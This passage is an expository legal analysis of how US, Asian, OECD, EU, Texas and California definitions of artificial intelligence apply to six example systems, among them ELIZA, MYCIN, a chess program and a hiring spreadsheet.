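The second alternative is harder to apply because "tasks requiring human-like cognition" has two readings. It may mean tasks that people have to think about. Choosing antibiotics and playing chess then both qualify, so the definition covers MYCIN and the chess program. But long division also qualifies, so the definition covers the pocket calculator too.

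The clause may instead mean tasks that nothing can do without human-like thought. MYCIN chooses drugs by linking rules, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through moves. Their success is evidence that these tasks don't require human-like thought, which would put both systems outside the clause. A machine could meet the clause only by thinking as people do, and there is no agreed test for that.

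ELIZA is a borderline case on either reading. Holding a conversation is a task that requires human-like communication, but it is debatable whether filling in reply templates counts as solving it.

ELIZA meets the third alternative, because Weizenbaum wrote its script to make it act like a human, specifically a psychotherapist. But the wording still has problems, which Gerke and Feldman described in *The Tricky Task of Defining AI in the Law*. They criticised three similar bills from 2017 and 2018, which took their categories from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They argued that nobody can prove that a machine thinks, and that if a machine need only act like a human in one respect, a calculator could qualify. They added that neural networks, which the bills gave as an example of systems that think like humans, are closer to fitting a line to data.

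They also thought that acting rationally was impossible to verify, because nobody can know the best outcome in advance. That objection has less force against section 238(g), which covers systems *designed* to act rationally. A minimax program is designed to do so, and anyone can read the formula it is built to maximise. The chess program therefore meets the fifth alternative, whatever "human-like" means.

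MYCIN could similarly qualify under the fourth, because its developers built it to approximate a specialist's reasoning. The hiring spreadsheet might also qualify, since its weights stand in for a recruiter's judgement, but it is unclear whether three multiplications and an addition are a technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task".

The definition therefore clearly covers the thermostat but may not cover the spreadsheet, even though only the spreadsheet can lead to someone losing a job. This hardly matters in a law about planning defence research, but it matters more when officials reuse the wording. In 2024 the White House budget office adopted the definition in a memorandum that set safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI, and added a note excluding systems whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules.

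### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI in Article 2 as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. It defines an "AI system" as an AI-based system that infers outputs with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability, so it has the same difficulty with "infers" as the EU definition. The verdicts below apply to the first definition, on which the second depends.

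Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI covers technology that, by artificial means, replaces the human intellectual abilities of cognition, reasoning and judgement. It also covers technology for information systems that use such means to process inputs and produce results.

| System | Section 238(g) | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Inside | Unclear | Unclear |
| MYCIN | Inside | Inside | Inside |
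| Minimax chess program | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| MENACE, matchboxes | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Thermostat | Inside | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights set by hand | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Korean definition excludes the matchboxes because they are not "electronic", but it includes the Pegasus version, which learns on a computer. ELIZA produces language without understanding it, and the Korean wording leaves unclear whether appearing to have an ability is enough. The dispute between McCarthy and Searle over the thermostat is also relevant, because an electronic thermostat has one of the listed abilities if registering that a room is cold counts as perception.

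Japan's wording depends on whether a system replaces human judgement rather than whether it resembles human intelligence, so it comes closer to what worries people about the hiring spreadsheet. A formula now assesses applicants whom a recruiter used to judge individually. But the employer used judgement to choose the weights, and the spreadsheet only does the arithmetic. The wording leaves open whether the spreadsheet replaces judgement or merely applies it.

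Uncertainty about whether a simple rule-based product counts as AI matters more to companies in South Korea than in Japan. Japan's law mainly promotes AI research and use, and it imposes no fines. South Korea's law requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, with fines of up to 30 million won for failing to do so. It also sets further safety requirements for the most heavily trained models.

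### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. McCarthy complained that nobody calls a system AI once it works, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet."

Chess is the usual example of a task that seems to require intelligence until a machine can do it. People long treated it as a test of intellect, but after Deep Blue's victory it was easy to say that the machine had merely calculated. Explaining how a program works can also make it seem less intelligent, as Weizenbaum hoped it would for ELIZA.

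The standard has moved more recently with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in typed conversation. Gerke and Feldman wrote in 2018 that no system had passed it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a human persona, 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, included for comparison, 23% of the time. A common reply to such results is that imitating a person in conversation was never proof of thought.

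This is a problem for a law that refers to human-like cognition. A judge in 1975 would probably have agreed that MYCIN's task required such cognition. A judge today, used to software that checks prescriptions automatically, might disagree, although neither the program nor the statute would have changed. A list of techniques also becomes outdated, but people can see when this happens because the list does not name a new method.

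American courts can partly solve this problem because they generally give words the meaning they had when Congress enacted the statute, which for section 238(g) was in 2018. But a court would still need evidence of which tasks people thought required human-like cognition that year, and people disagreed about that in 2018 too.

Japan's replacement test is less exposed to the effect, because it depends on whether people once did the machine's work by thinking, which is a matter of history. The drawback is that a machine that meets the test will always meet it. Offices once employed people called computers to do arithmetic by hand, so a pocket calculator has as good a claim to be covered as any chess program.

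## The inference definition, clause by clause

A definition that refers to human intelligence leaves a court to decide what intelligence is. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy democracies, instead described what an AI system does with its input. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which covers more than 80 official and technical documents, traces most definitions in laws and standards back to the OECD's work. The EU adapted the OECD's 2023 wording for Article 3(1) of the AI Act. US federal law still contains the 2019 wording, which does not include the word "infers".

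### The 2019 wording in US law

The OECD wrote its first definition for the AI principles its members adopted in May 2019. It covered any machine-based system that can, for objectives defined by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The US Congress used almost the same sentence in a law on federal AI research, and that definition is now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

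The thermostat meets every part of that sentence. It is a machine, the household gives it the objective of 20 degrees, it decides when to run the heating, and the room gets warmer. The hiring spreadsheet meets it too. The employer defines the objective of finding applicants worth interviewing, and the totals influence who gets an interview.

The statute has a second sentence, which Saint Louis University reproduces in a library guide. It describes AI systems as using inputs from machines and people to do three things:

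- (A) perceive their surroundings, real or virtual;
- (B) turn those perceptions into models by analysing them "in an automated manner";
- (C) use "model inference" to suggest options for information or action.

The thermostat senses the temperature but builds no model from its readings. The spreadsheet perceives nothing, since a person types in the scores, and the employer chose its weights by hand. Both systems fall outside the definition if the three steps are conditions, but inside it if the steps only describe what AI systems typically do. Only the first sentence states what the term "means", which suggests that the second is just a description. But courts are reluctant to treat part of a statute as having no effect, so it is unclear whether the definition covers either system.

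The second sentence may also exclude MYCIN. In 2019 the OECD explained that people can build a model, and that it can rest on expert knowledge as well as data. MYCIN's rules are a model in that sense. But the American text refers to analysis "in an automated manner", and MYCIN's developers wrote the rules themselves. If the three steps are conditions, the statute excludes MYCIN, while the OECD's explanation includes it.

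These doubts matter little in a law that organises research, but they matter more because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and President Trump's order of January 2025 both adopted its definition.

### The 2023 revision

OECD members approved new wording in November 2023. The OECD published its reasons for each change.

| 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems acquire objectives in training, as ChatGPT partly did by imitating human text |
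| "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To stress the role of input, including rules and data |
| Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | To make clear that generative AI is covered |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to a speaker |

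The OECD (2024) uses the definition to set out what counts as an AI system in its recommendation on AI. That recommendation is not legally binding, so nobody is penalized if the definition covers too much. But the EU put the wording into a regulation that carries fines.

The EU also changed the definition's structure. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. Article 3(1) includes both in the definition itself, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition.

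### The six elements other than inference

The European Commission interprets **"machine-based"** as "computationally driven" and accepts even biological systems that can compute. ELIZA, MYCIN, the chess program, the spreadsheet and the Pegasus version of MENACE all run on computers, so they qualify, as does a thermostat with a microchip. An old thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room cools is doubtful, because it is hard to say whether the strip computes anything. MENACE's matchboxes are doubtful for a similar reason. They store the odds and determine each move, but a person has to shake them and count the beads.

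Recital 12 of the AI Act explains **autonomy** as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. The Commission excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A system that needs typed input still counts as autonomous if it produces the output by itself, so the spreadsheet does too. One of the Commission's examples is an expert system that turns a person's input into a recommendation, and MYCIN fits that description.

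The Commission's guidelines describe an independent output as one that a human has not "explicitly and exactly specified", which could make the autonomy element much stricter. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* points out that if this phrase excludes systems that follow human-written rules, autonomy becomes almost the same test as inference. If it does not, autonomy just means automation, which ordinary software also has. The expert system example supports the weaker reading, since people write an expert system's rules. The phrase favors treating the matchboxes as autonomous, because the beads determine the move even though a person does all the work.

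**Adaptiveness** is present in only one of the six systems, MENACE. Recital 12 describes it as "self-learning capabilities", so ELIZA does not qualify, because its replies vary but its rules stay the same. Adaptiveness is optional under the definition, so this difference does not change any verdict.

**Objectives.** Explicit objectives are goals that developers encode directly. The Commission describes implicit objectives as goals that an observer can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. An observer could probably deduce a goal from almost any useful program. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from the purpose for which its provider sells it. For example, a chess program's objective is a high score, even if it is sold as entertainment.

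**Outputs.** Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions after the words "such as", so other outputs can also count. The Commission accepts that software has made predictions for decades and that systems without AI also make recommendations. Its example of a recommendation is suggesting a candidate to hire, which becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. The hiring spreadsheet's output therefore changes from a recommendation to a decision when the recruiter stops reading applications below the cut-off.

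**Influence.** The output must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". The Commission takes this to mean that AI systems are "not passive", and counts data flows and software as virtual environments. Conventus Law's *EU*, a legal commentary, objects that it is unclear what this adds to giving an output. The clause does not separate AI from simpler machines, because the thermostat has the most direct influence of the six.

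| System | Objective | Output | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Keep the user talking (implicit) | Content | What the user types next |
| MYCIN | Identify bacteria and choose drugs | Recommendation | The doctor's prescription |
| Minimax chess program | Reach the best-scoring position | Decision | The game |
| MENACE | Win, or at least draw | Decision | The game |
| Thermostat | Keep the room near 20 degrees | Decision | The room's temperature |
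| Hiring spreadsheet | Find applicants with 70 points or more | Recommendation or decision | Who gets an interview |

The Commission also distinguishes AI outputs from others by saying that AI systems can handle complex relationships in data and "generally generate more nuanced outputs". That criterion would exclude the thermostat, but it is a matter of degree, and Article 3(1) does not mention nuance or complexity. In practice, whether a system counts as AI depends on the word "infers".

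### Two readings of "infers"

On one reading, inference happens while a system is running, when it works out an output, such as a label, from an input, such as a photograph. On the other reading, inference happens mainly while people are building the system. The system derives a method from data, and "how to generate outputs" refers to that method.

The OECD explained its wording in the first sense, writing that a system infers when it "computes an output by processing the input through one or more models". Its example is an object-recognition neural network, which it describes as an algebraic expression made up of additions, multiplications and certain nonlinear operations.

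The hiring spreadsheet fits that description well. Its weighted total consists of multiplications and additions, and its cut-off is a nonlinear operation. A neural network is much larger and gets its numbers from data, but the run-time reading doesn't depend on size or on where the numbers come from. Under that reading, all the systems meet the definition except the matchboxes, which are unclear because they may not be machine-based. The OECD's word "model" might exclude the thermostat, but it appears in the explanation, not in the definition.

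The building reading gives almost the opposite result. It excludes ELIZA, MYCIN, the chess program, the thermostat and the hand-weighted spreadsheet, because people supplied their methods and none was derived from data. The Pegasus version of MENACE falls within the definition because it works out its odds from the results of its games. It learns in use and not before release, but the Commission writes that deriving a model is not limited to the building phase. Deep Blue also falls within the definition, because it calculated its opening scores from recorded games. Whether a spreadsheet with fitted weights would qualify is a separate dispute about simple statistical formulas.

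The AI Act leaves open whether inference means generating outputs or deriving the model that generates them. The official explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, defines the capability to infer as both "the process of obtaining the outputs" and a capability "to derive models or algorithms" from inputs or data. This may mean that a system needs both, or that the term has two senses. The Commission's guidelines do not settle this. Their passage on autonomy equates a system's inference capacity with its capacity to generate outputs, but a later passage assigns the phrase "infers, how to generate outputs" to the building phase.

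There are good arguments for each reading. The run-time reading fits the phrase "from the input it receives", which most naturally describes a system in use. Recital 12 also supports it by stating that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, which points to the OECD's explanation. But this reading makes "infers" mean little more than "computes", although the same recital calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI and requires the definition to distinguish AI from simpler traditional software. The building reading accounts better for the word "how".

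Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, defend a version of the second reading. In their example, a program that decides whether refugees get asylum is AI if it learned its method from past cases, because it inferred how to decide. If it applies human-defined rules, it is not AI, because it infers only the decision. They also exclude compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, however complicated the compiler's logic.

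The two asylum programs could reject the same person for the same bad reason, but only one would be subject to the Act. Hermanns and colleagues acknowledge that their reading excludes rule-based systems even when their use is very risky. They cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that complex rule-based systems should be covered because they can share AI's risks, such as a lack of transparency. The French welfare agency's system, with its millions of lines of code, is a good example.

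One argument for the narrower reading is that other laws, including data protection and anti-discrimination law, still apply to a rule-based asylum program. Another is that a lawyer who obtains the program's rules can read them, unlike the weights of a large neural network. This second argument is convincing for the hiring spreadsheet, which has three weights, but much less so for software that nobody can read in full.

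Most companies will never have to choose between the readings. Both cover the neural networks behind today's AI products, and Hermanns and colleagues expect most systems in question to have learned from data. The choice matters for systems in which people wrote all the rules.

### Recital 12 and MYCIN

Recital 12 lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The second kind infers from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". But the recital also says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Council's 2022 draft contained the same conflict, but it at least gave expert systems as an example of a knowledge-based approach. The final recital does not mention expert systems.

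Neither half of the recital can be taken entirely literally. Conventus Law observes that "all computer programs use logic", and Hermanns and colleagues say the same of symbolic representation, so a literal reading of the first half would cover every program. A literal reading of the second half would exclude nearly every expert system, and the reference to encoded knowledge would then have little purpose.

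Hermanns and colleagues try to reconcile the two by asking whether a logic-based system infers *how* to reach its answer. They imagine an asylum program that first works out a method for deciding a case and then applies it. That program would be AI, but they doubt that a purely logic-based version could exist, and an informal survey of logicians gave them no reason to think otherwise. They add that expert systems that draw elaborate inferences from a large knowledge base may be an exception.

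MYCIN shows why the exception is hard to apply. The program links its rules afresh for each patient, so in a sense it infers a route to its answer. But it finds every route by the same fixed procedure, backward chaining, so a strict reader could compare it to the compiler. The facts about MYCIN are not in dispute, but the recital's wording alone does not make clear which description should decide whether the exception applies.

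Another part of the Act supports including it. Article 10 sets rules for the data used in high-risk systems, and its sixth paragraph deals with high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", so the legislators evidently thought such systems exist. The European Union kept the phrase when it rewrote that paragraph in July 2026, and it left Article 3(1) unchanged. If the definition required learning from data, the paragraph would apply to almost no systems.

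The Commission's guidelines go further, listing expert systems among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches in paragraph 39 and describing how they "reason" using operations such as searching, matching and chaining. The paragraph's "prominent example" of AI is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which developers built by encoding the knowledge of medical experts and which draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. MYCIN very nearly fits this description.

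Paragraph 55 is harder to reconcile with this. The Commission contrasts the AI in self-driving cars with simpler systems that rely on existing data or on rules fixed in advance. Its example of the simpler kind is "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", but it does not explain which medical expert systems are not AI. The passage could also describe MYCIN, whose rules are fixed in advance.

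Paragraph 55 may refer to products that are labelled "expert systems" but only look up a fixed answer, and paragraph 39 to programs that link rules into a chain of reasoning. That reading would fit both paragraphs and the recital, and the word "certain" allows it. Or the Commission may have had complexity in mind, in which case a small expert system might fall outside the definition and a large one inside. Paragraph 39 describes MYCIN much more closely than paragraph 55 does, so the guidelines favour putting the program inside. They do not bind the Court of Justice, and a company selling a modern version of MYCIN would have to rely on the less specific words of the recital.

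Most of the other rule-based systems are easier to classify. The thermostat and the hand-weighted spreadsheet apply rules that people defined, without combining them into new conclusions, so recital 12 puts both outside the definition. That makes sense for the thermostat, but excluding the spreadsheet makes the definition under-inclusive, because the Act treats software for filtering job applications as high-risk.

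ELIZA also falls outside the definition. Its script contains rules for wording replies, and Weizenbaum regarded drawing inferences as something for a later version. Paragraph 39 of the Commission's text refers to "matching" as a way of reasoning from experts' knowledge, and ELIZA's script contains no knowledge of psychotherapy. A lawyer could still argue that ELIZA's pattern matching counts.

The chess program is the exception. Its board, legal moves and scoring formula are together a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved", and the program works out its move from them. The Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" in its list of covered approaches but later excludes a minimax chess program by name. The recital's wording does not settle whether the program meets this clause.

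The first questions that Bulgarian judges sent to the Court of Justice about the Act do not ask it to interpret "infers". The European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the questions from a phone-billing case, which concern matters such as the customer's right to know which algorithm calculated his invoices. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a second case from the same Bulgarian court, in which a court expert used software to help prepare a report in a dispute between two insurers. The judges ask whether high-risk AI includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The word "or" suggests that they are unsure whether automation alone is enough. The Court of Justice could clarify the definition in its answer, but it could also answer on other grounds, since the expert was not a judge and the Act's list refers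 to systems that assist judicial authorities.

### The same wording without the recital

Several US states have used the inference wording without recital 12. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) defines an AI system as "any machine-based system" that, for any explicit or implicit objective, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition, which has applied since January 2026, doesn't mention autonomy or adaptiveness and, more importantly, has no exception for rules written by people. The legislature also directed that the law be "broadly construed" to promote its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks of AI.

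The Texas bill began with a much narrower definition. *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, by the bill's sponsor, Capriglione, limited AI to machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models for tasks normally associated with human intelligence. That wording would have excluded ELIZA, MYCIN, the textbook chess program, the thermostat and the hand-weighted spreadsheet. The bill then adopted the international wording, which could cover all of them.

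A Texas court has no equivalent of recital 12, which includes deriving models from data in inference, and would probably start from the ordinary meaning of "infer", which is to draw a conclusion from known facts. MYCIN does that, and Shortliffe used the word for it. The chess program does it too, when it concludes from the opponent's possible replies that a move is bad. Filling in a template, comparing a temperature with a limit or adding up weighted scores is less clearly drawing a conclusion.

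| System | Running reading of "infers" | Building reading | EU, with recital 12 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Inside | Outside | Outside | Unclear |
| MYCIN | Inside | Outside | Unclear | Inside |
| Minimax chess program | Inside | Outside | Unclear | Inside |
| MENACE, matchboxes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| MENACE, Pegasus program | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
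| Thermostat | Inside | Outside | Outside | Unclear |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights set by hand | Inside | Outside | Outside | Unclear |

Five of the seven verdicts change from the EU definition to the Texas one, all towards coverage. The Texas definition is therefore less likely to miss a harmful rule-based system but more likely to cover a harmless one. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* calls it expansive for a different reason, which is that it is not limited to generative AI. The direction to construe the law broadly might help a court to cover the spreadsheet but not the thermostat, because covering software that rejects job applicants serves the law's aim of protecting people and covering a thermostat does not.

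California's wording, which Assembly Bill 2885 inserted into several state laws in 2024, is similar but refers to an "engineered or machine-based system". The added word "engineered" means the definition covers the matchboxes. They may not be a machine, but Michie certainly engineered them, and they work out which moves to favour from the results of past games. California's definition has no exception for human-written rules either, so the results for the other systems are the same as in Texas.

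The consequences of meeting a legal definition of AI depend on the rest of the law. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the Texas law applies to every system that meets its definition, not only those in high-risk uses, and that the definition is consistent with the one in Colorado's AI Act. Because the Texas law has no risk criterion to exclude harmless systems, it relies on its individual prohibitions being narrow. For example, the introduced bill would have banned developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it stated that a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough to show intent. An employer whose spreadsheet happened to disadvantage older applicants would not have broken that rule. The enacted law also defines a "consumer" as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context and excludes anyone acting in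 an employment context. Even if a court held that the hiring spreadsheet was AI, the law's consumer protections would not cover the rejected applicants.

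## Systems that lawmakers exclude by name

Lawmakers who want a definition of AI to last make it broad, but a broad definition can cover software they never meant to regulate. They often correct for this by excluding some software by name, such as spreadsheets, calculators or chess programs.

Exclusions by name are easy to apply. A shopkeeper may not know whether her software "infers" anything, but she knows it is a spreadsheet. However, a product's name doesn't show how people use it. Lawyers can also dispute what a list leaves out. If a rule exempts calculators, a lawyer can argue that the definition would otherwise have covered them, and that it still covers a similar device not on the list.

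The European Commission, two Californian agencies and the White House budget office have published exclusions that match some of the six test systems closely enough to settle whether those systems count as AI.

### Spreadsheets and averages in the EU

Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines, writing that some systems can "infer in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". It describes four groups: certain optimisation methods, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction. The optimisation methods mainly raise the question of formulas fitted to data.

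Article 3(1) makes inference a yes-or-no condition, but under the guidelines a system can infer and still infer too little to qualify as AI. A system's ability to adjust its own output also resembles adaptiveness, which Article 3(1) treats as optional.

Basic data processing means following explicit, predefined instructions, with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. The Commission's examples are a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, software that averages survey answers, and standard spreadsheet software without AI features. The Commission also excludes programs that only describe data, such as a dashboard of total sales and average sales per region, reasoning that the dashboard does not recommend how to sell more.

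The hand-weighted hiring spreadsheet recommends whom to interview, so it does more than describe data. But it still counts as basic data processing, which falls outside the definition, because the employer fixed every step of the calculation and the spreadsheet doesn't learn or model anything. The Commission's exclusion doesn't depend on how people use the software, so the spreadsheet is excluded even when it rejects applicants automatically.

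The exclusion covers spreadsheet software such as Microsoft Excel, but not necessarily everything people build with it. If an employer builds a scoring spreadsheet and derives its weights from data on past employees, the system has arguably learned during its development. It would then no longer count as basic data processing, even though it opens in the same program and looks the same on the screen.

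"Basic" also refers to the kind of operation, not the amount. The French welfare agency's payment software has millions of lines of code, but it too applies fixed rules that people wrote, so it fits the Commission's description unless a court regards linking so many rules as logical inference.

The simplest prediction system in the guidelines forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. If the last seven days reached 10, 12, 11, 13, 12, 14 and 12 degrees, the forecast is 12. Other systems predict a share price from its historical average, or the time a support desk will need from its past average. The Commission accepts that these systems may technically use machine learning, since they calculate a number from data, but excludes them because of their performance.

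Few people would call these examples AI, and none of them is dangerous. The general rule behind them is more troubling because it excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", which makes a system's status depend on how well it works rather than how it was built. Suppose a company trains a large neural network on weather records, and its forecasts are no better than last week's average. Read literally, the rule excludes the network from the definition unless the company improves its forecasts.

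The same reading would produce a worse result in hiring. Suppose a neural network predicts applicants' job performance no more accurately than giving everyone the average score would. The average treats all applicants alike, but the network still ranks them, so it rejects some on the basis of noise. The literal rule would exempt the network from the Act because it works badly. The Commission probably did not intend this, since all its examples calculate averages, but a company with a poor model could rely on the wording.

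### The chess program and MYCIN

The Commission describes classical heuristics as experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions where an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function to assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". Like other textbook chess programs, it cannot search to the end of most games, so it estimates its chances with a formula. Recital 12 alone left the program's status unclear, but the guidelines put it outside the definition.

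The Commission's reason would also exclude MYCIN, whose rules came from specialists rather than patient records. Yet paragraph 39 counts early medical expert systems as AI. It also counts search methods, and minimax is one of the best known.

Expert knowledge doesn't distinguish MYCIN from the chess program, because the chess formula also contains knowledge, such as the value of a pawn and the importance of a safe king. MYCIN applies logical rules, but it also approximates, as heuristics do, because its certainty factors were specialists' estimates. It links its rules differently for each patient, but minimax also works through a different set of moves for each position.

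The best explanation for treating diagnostic and chess programs differently is that a wrong diagnosis can injure someone and a wrong chess move cannot. That distinction suits the Act's purpose, but it belongs in the risk criterion rather than the definition of an AI system. The Commission itself writes that whether software is an AI system should depend on its architecture and functionality.

Deep Blue is harder to classify than the textbook program. It relied mainly on search and a hand-written formula, but its scores for opening moves came from recorded games, so the exclusion for programs that need no prior learning does not clearly apply. The Commission might answer that counting which moves strong players chose, and how often they won, is only a basic statistical rule. But no basic statistical rule could match the performance of the whole machine, which beat the world champion. Its status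 remains unclear because the guidelines do not explain how to classify a system when one part of it would count as AI and another would not.

On the optimisation exclusion, the legal blog Data Protection Report says that a system combining an excluded method with other techniques would probably lose the exclusion, because it could no longer count as simple. By that reasoning, Deep Blue would fall within the definition of AI. The blog also takes the Commission's chess example to refer to a "ground-breaking and highly complex" computer that had not learned from data, a description that is only partly true of Deep Blue.

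Chess programs that clearly learn are easier to classify, and both AlphaZero and Stockfish fall inside the definition. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, and this matches the Commission's account of reinforcement learning. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches much as the textbook program does, but since 2020 it has scored positions with a small neural network. Replacing a hand-written scoring formula with a trained one brings a chess program inside the definition without making it more dangerous. The consequences are slight, because a chess program inside the definition still meets none of the Act's tests for risk.

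The Commission's wording is ambiguous about MENACE. It excludes classical heuristics, which it says typically use "trial-and-error strategies", but includes reinforcement learning, which it also describes as learning by trial and error. The sensible dividing line is whether the program keeps what it learns from its trials. By that test, the definition covers the Pegasus version of MENACE, which changes its odds after every game, but not a program that tries several moves, picks one and stores nothing.

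ELIZA falls outside the definition. The Commission accepts some older language software as AI, but its example is a program that identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence to extract its meaning, whereas ELIZA finds keywords and fills in templates.

### Examples without a principle

The blog Data Protection Report wrote that the examples in the draft guidelines "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic". In its view, the Commission had "replicated and magnified" the contradiction in recital 12 between excluding human-written rules and including expert systems. Its best guess was that the definition covers complex rules but not basic ones, whoever wrote them, though it found no clear line between basic and advanced methods. The final version of July 2025 still contains these examples.

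For the optimisation group, the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The law firm Linklaters objects that this is "hardly a principled basis" for a definition and connects it to the idea that AI is whatever computers cannot yet do. Age does not supply the missing principle either, because an age test would exclude MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, before most of the software in use today.

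The Commission says that no exhaustive list is possible and that each system needs its own assessment. A closed list would indeed go out of date, and a definition with seven elements will always produce borderline cases. But people can apply an example to a new case only if they know the reason for it. A company whose software is neither a spreadsheet nor a chess program has to guess which it resembles more, and in what respect. The Commission also rules out any "automatic determination", so even the maker of a minimax program cannot rely on the example to be sure that its program is excluded.

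Linklaters thinks this may matter little in practice, because the heavily regulated uses usually involve technology that is plainly AI. This argument is weaker for hiring and welfare payments, where simple formulas can be enough.

Data Protection Report advises companies to check first whether their use of a tool could fall into a high-risk category or need transparency measures, and to consider the definition of AI only if it could. For banned practices, it says that arguing over whether a tool is AI may be pointless, since other laws probably apply as well. The only tools it would rule out at the outset are traditional programs with no AI additions that are "not used in automated decision-making". The Commission's spreadsheet example has no such condition, but Californian regulators have written a similar one into law.

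### Spreadsheets that decide, in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" instead of AI. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on this technology. That part applies to "significant decisions" about people, including hiring, promotion and dismissal, according to the employment law firm Littler.

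The definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to entirely or substantially replace human decision-making. The National Law Review lists spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters among the exclusions, but these tools are excluded only while they leave the decision to a person. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted businesses to understand that they could not avoid their duties by setting up one of the listed technologies to make significant decisions without human involvement.

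Human involvement has a precise meaning in the rules. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them, the human reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a recruiter sees the hiring spreadsheet's totals but still reads every application and may invite someone with 65 points, the spreadsheet is not covered. If the recruiter reads only the applications with at least 70 points, it is covered, because nobody reviews the rest. Approving the list of rejections without reading it doesn't change this, because that fails the second condition. It is also covered even if a person marks the written applications, because the marking takes place before there is any output to review. The file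 and its formula are the same in every case, so the result depends only on what the recruiter does.

The agency first tried to draw this line with examples. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) described two uses of a spreadsheet in promotions:

- **Covered.** A business runs a regression, a statistical method for relating characteristics to outcomes, on data about its best managers. It then looks for the same characteristics among junior employees to decide whom to promote.
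- **Not covered.** A manager types in the evaluation scores that managers and colleagues gave to junior employees. The spreadsheet calculates a final score for each, and the manager uses it to decide whom to promote. The agency reasoned that this manager was using the spreadsheet "merely to organize human decisionmakers' evaluations".

Like the manager's spreadsheet, the hiring spreadsheet combines scores, at least one of which comes from a human marker. But the manager decides after seeing the totals, while the hiring spreadsheet's cut-off can determine the outcome by itself. The weights also do more than organise other people's opinions, since changing them can turn an invitation into a rejection. A version with weights fitted to past employees is closer to the regression example.

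The manager's exemption also fitted poorly with the rest of the 2024 text, which covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. A final score that determines promotions looks very much like a primary factor.

After public criticism, the agency limited the definition to uses without human involvement, which it called higher-risk, and deleted the examples as "unnecessary at this time". The final wording does not cover the manager's spreadsheet if she considers the totals together with what else she knows about each person, but it probably does if she simply promotes the highest scorers. This is clearer than the draft, but a score can still dominate a recruiter's judgement and fall outside the definition if the recruiter reviews each case. A rejected applicant has little chance of finding out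 how careful that review was.

The agency also removed its definition of AI because the final rules no longer used the term. One commenter worried that companies would claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition, including AI.

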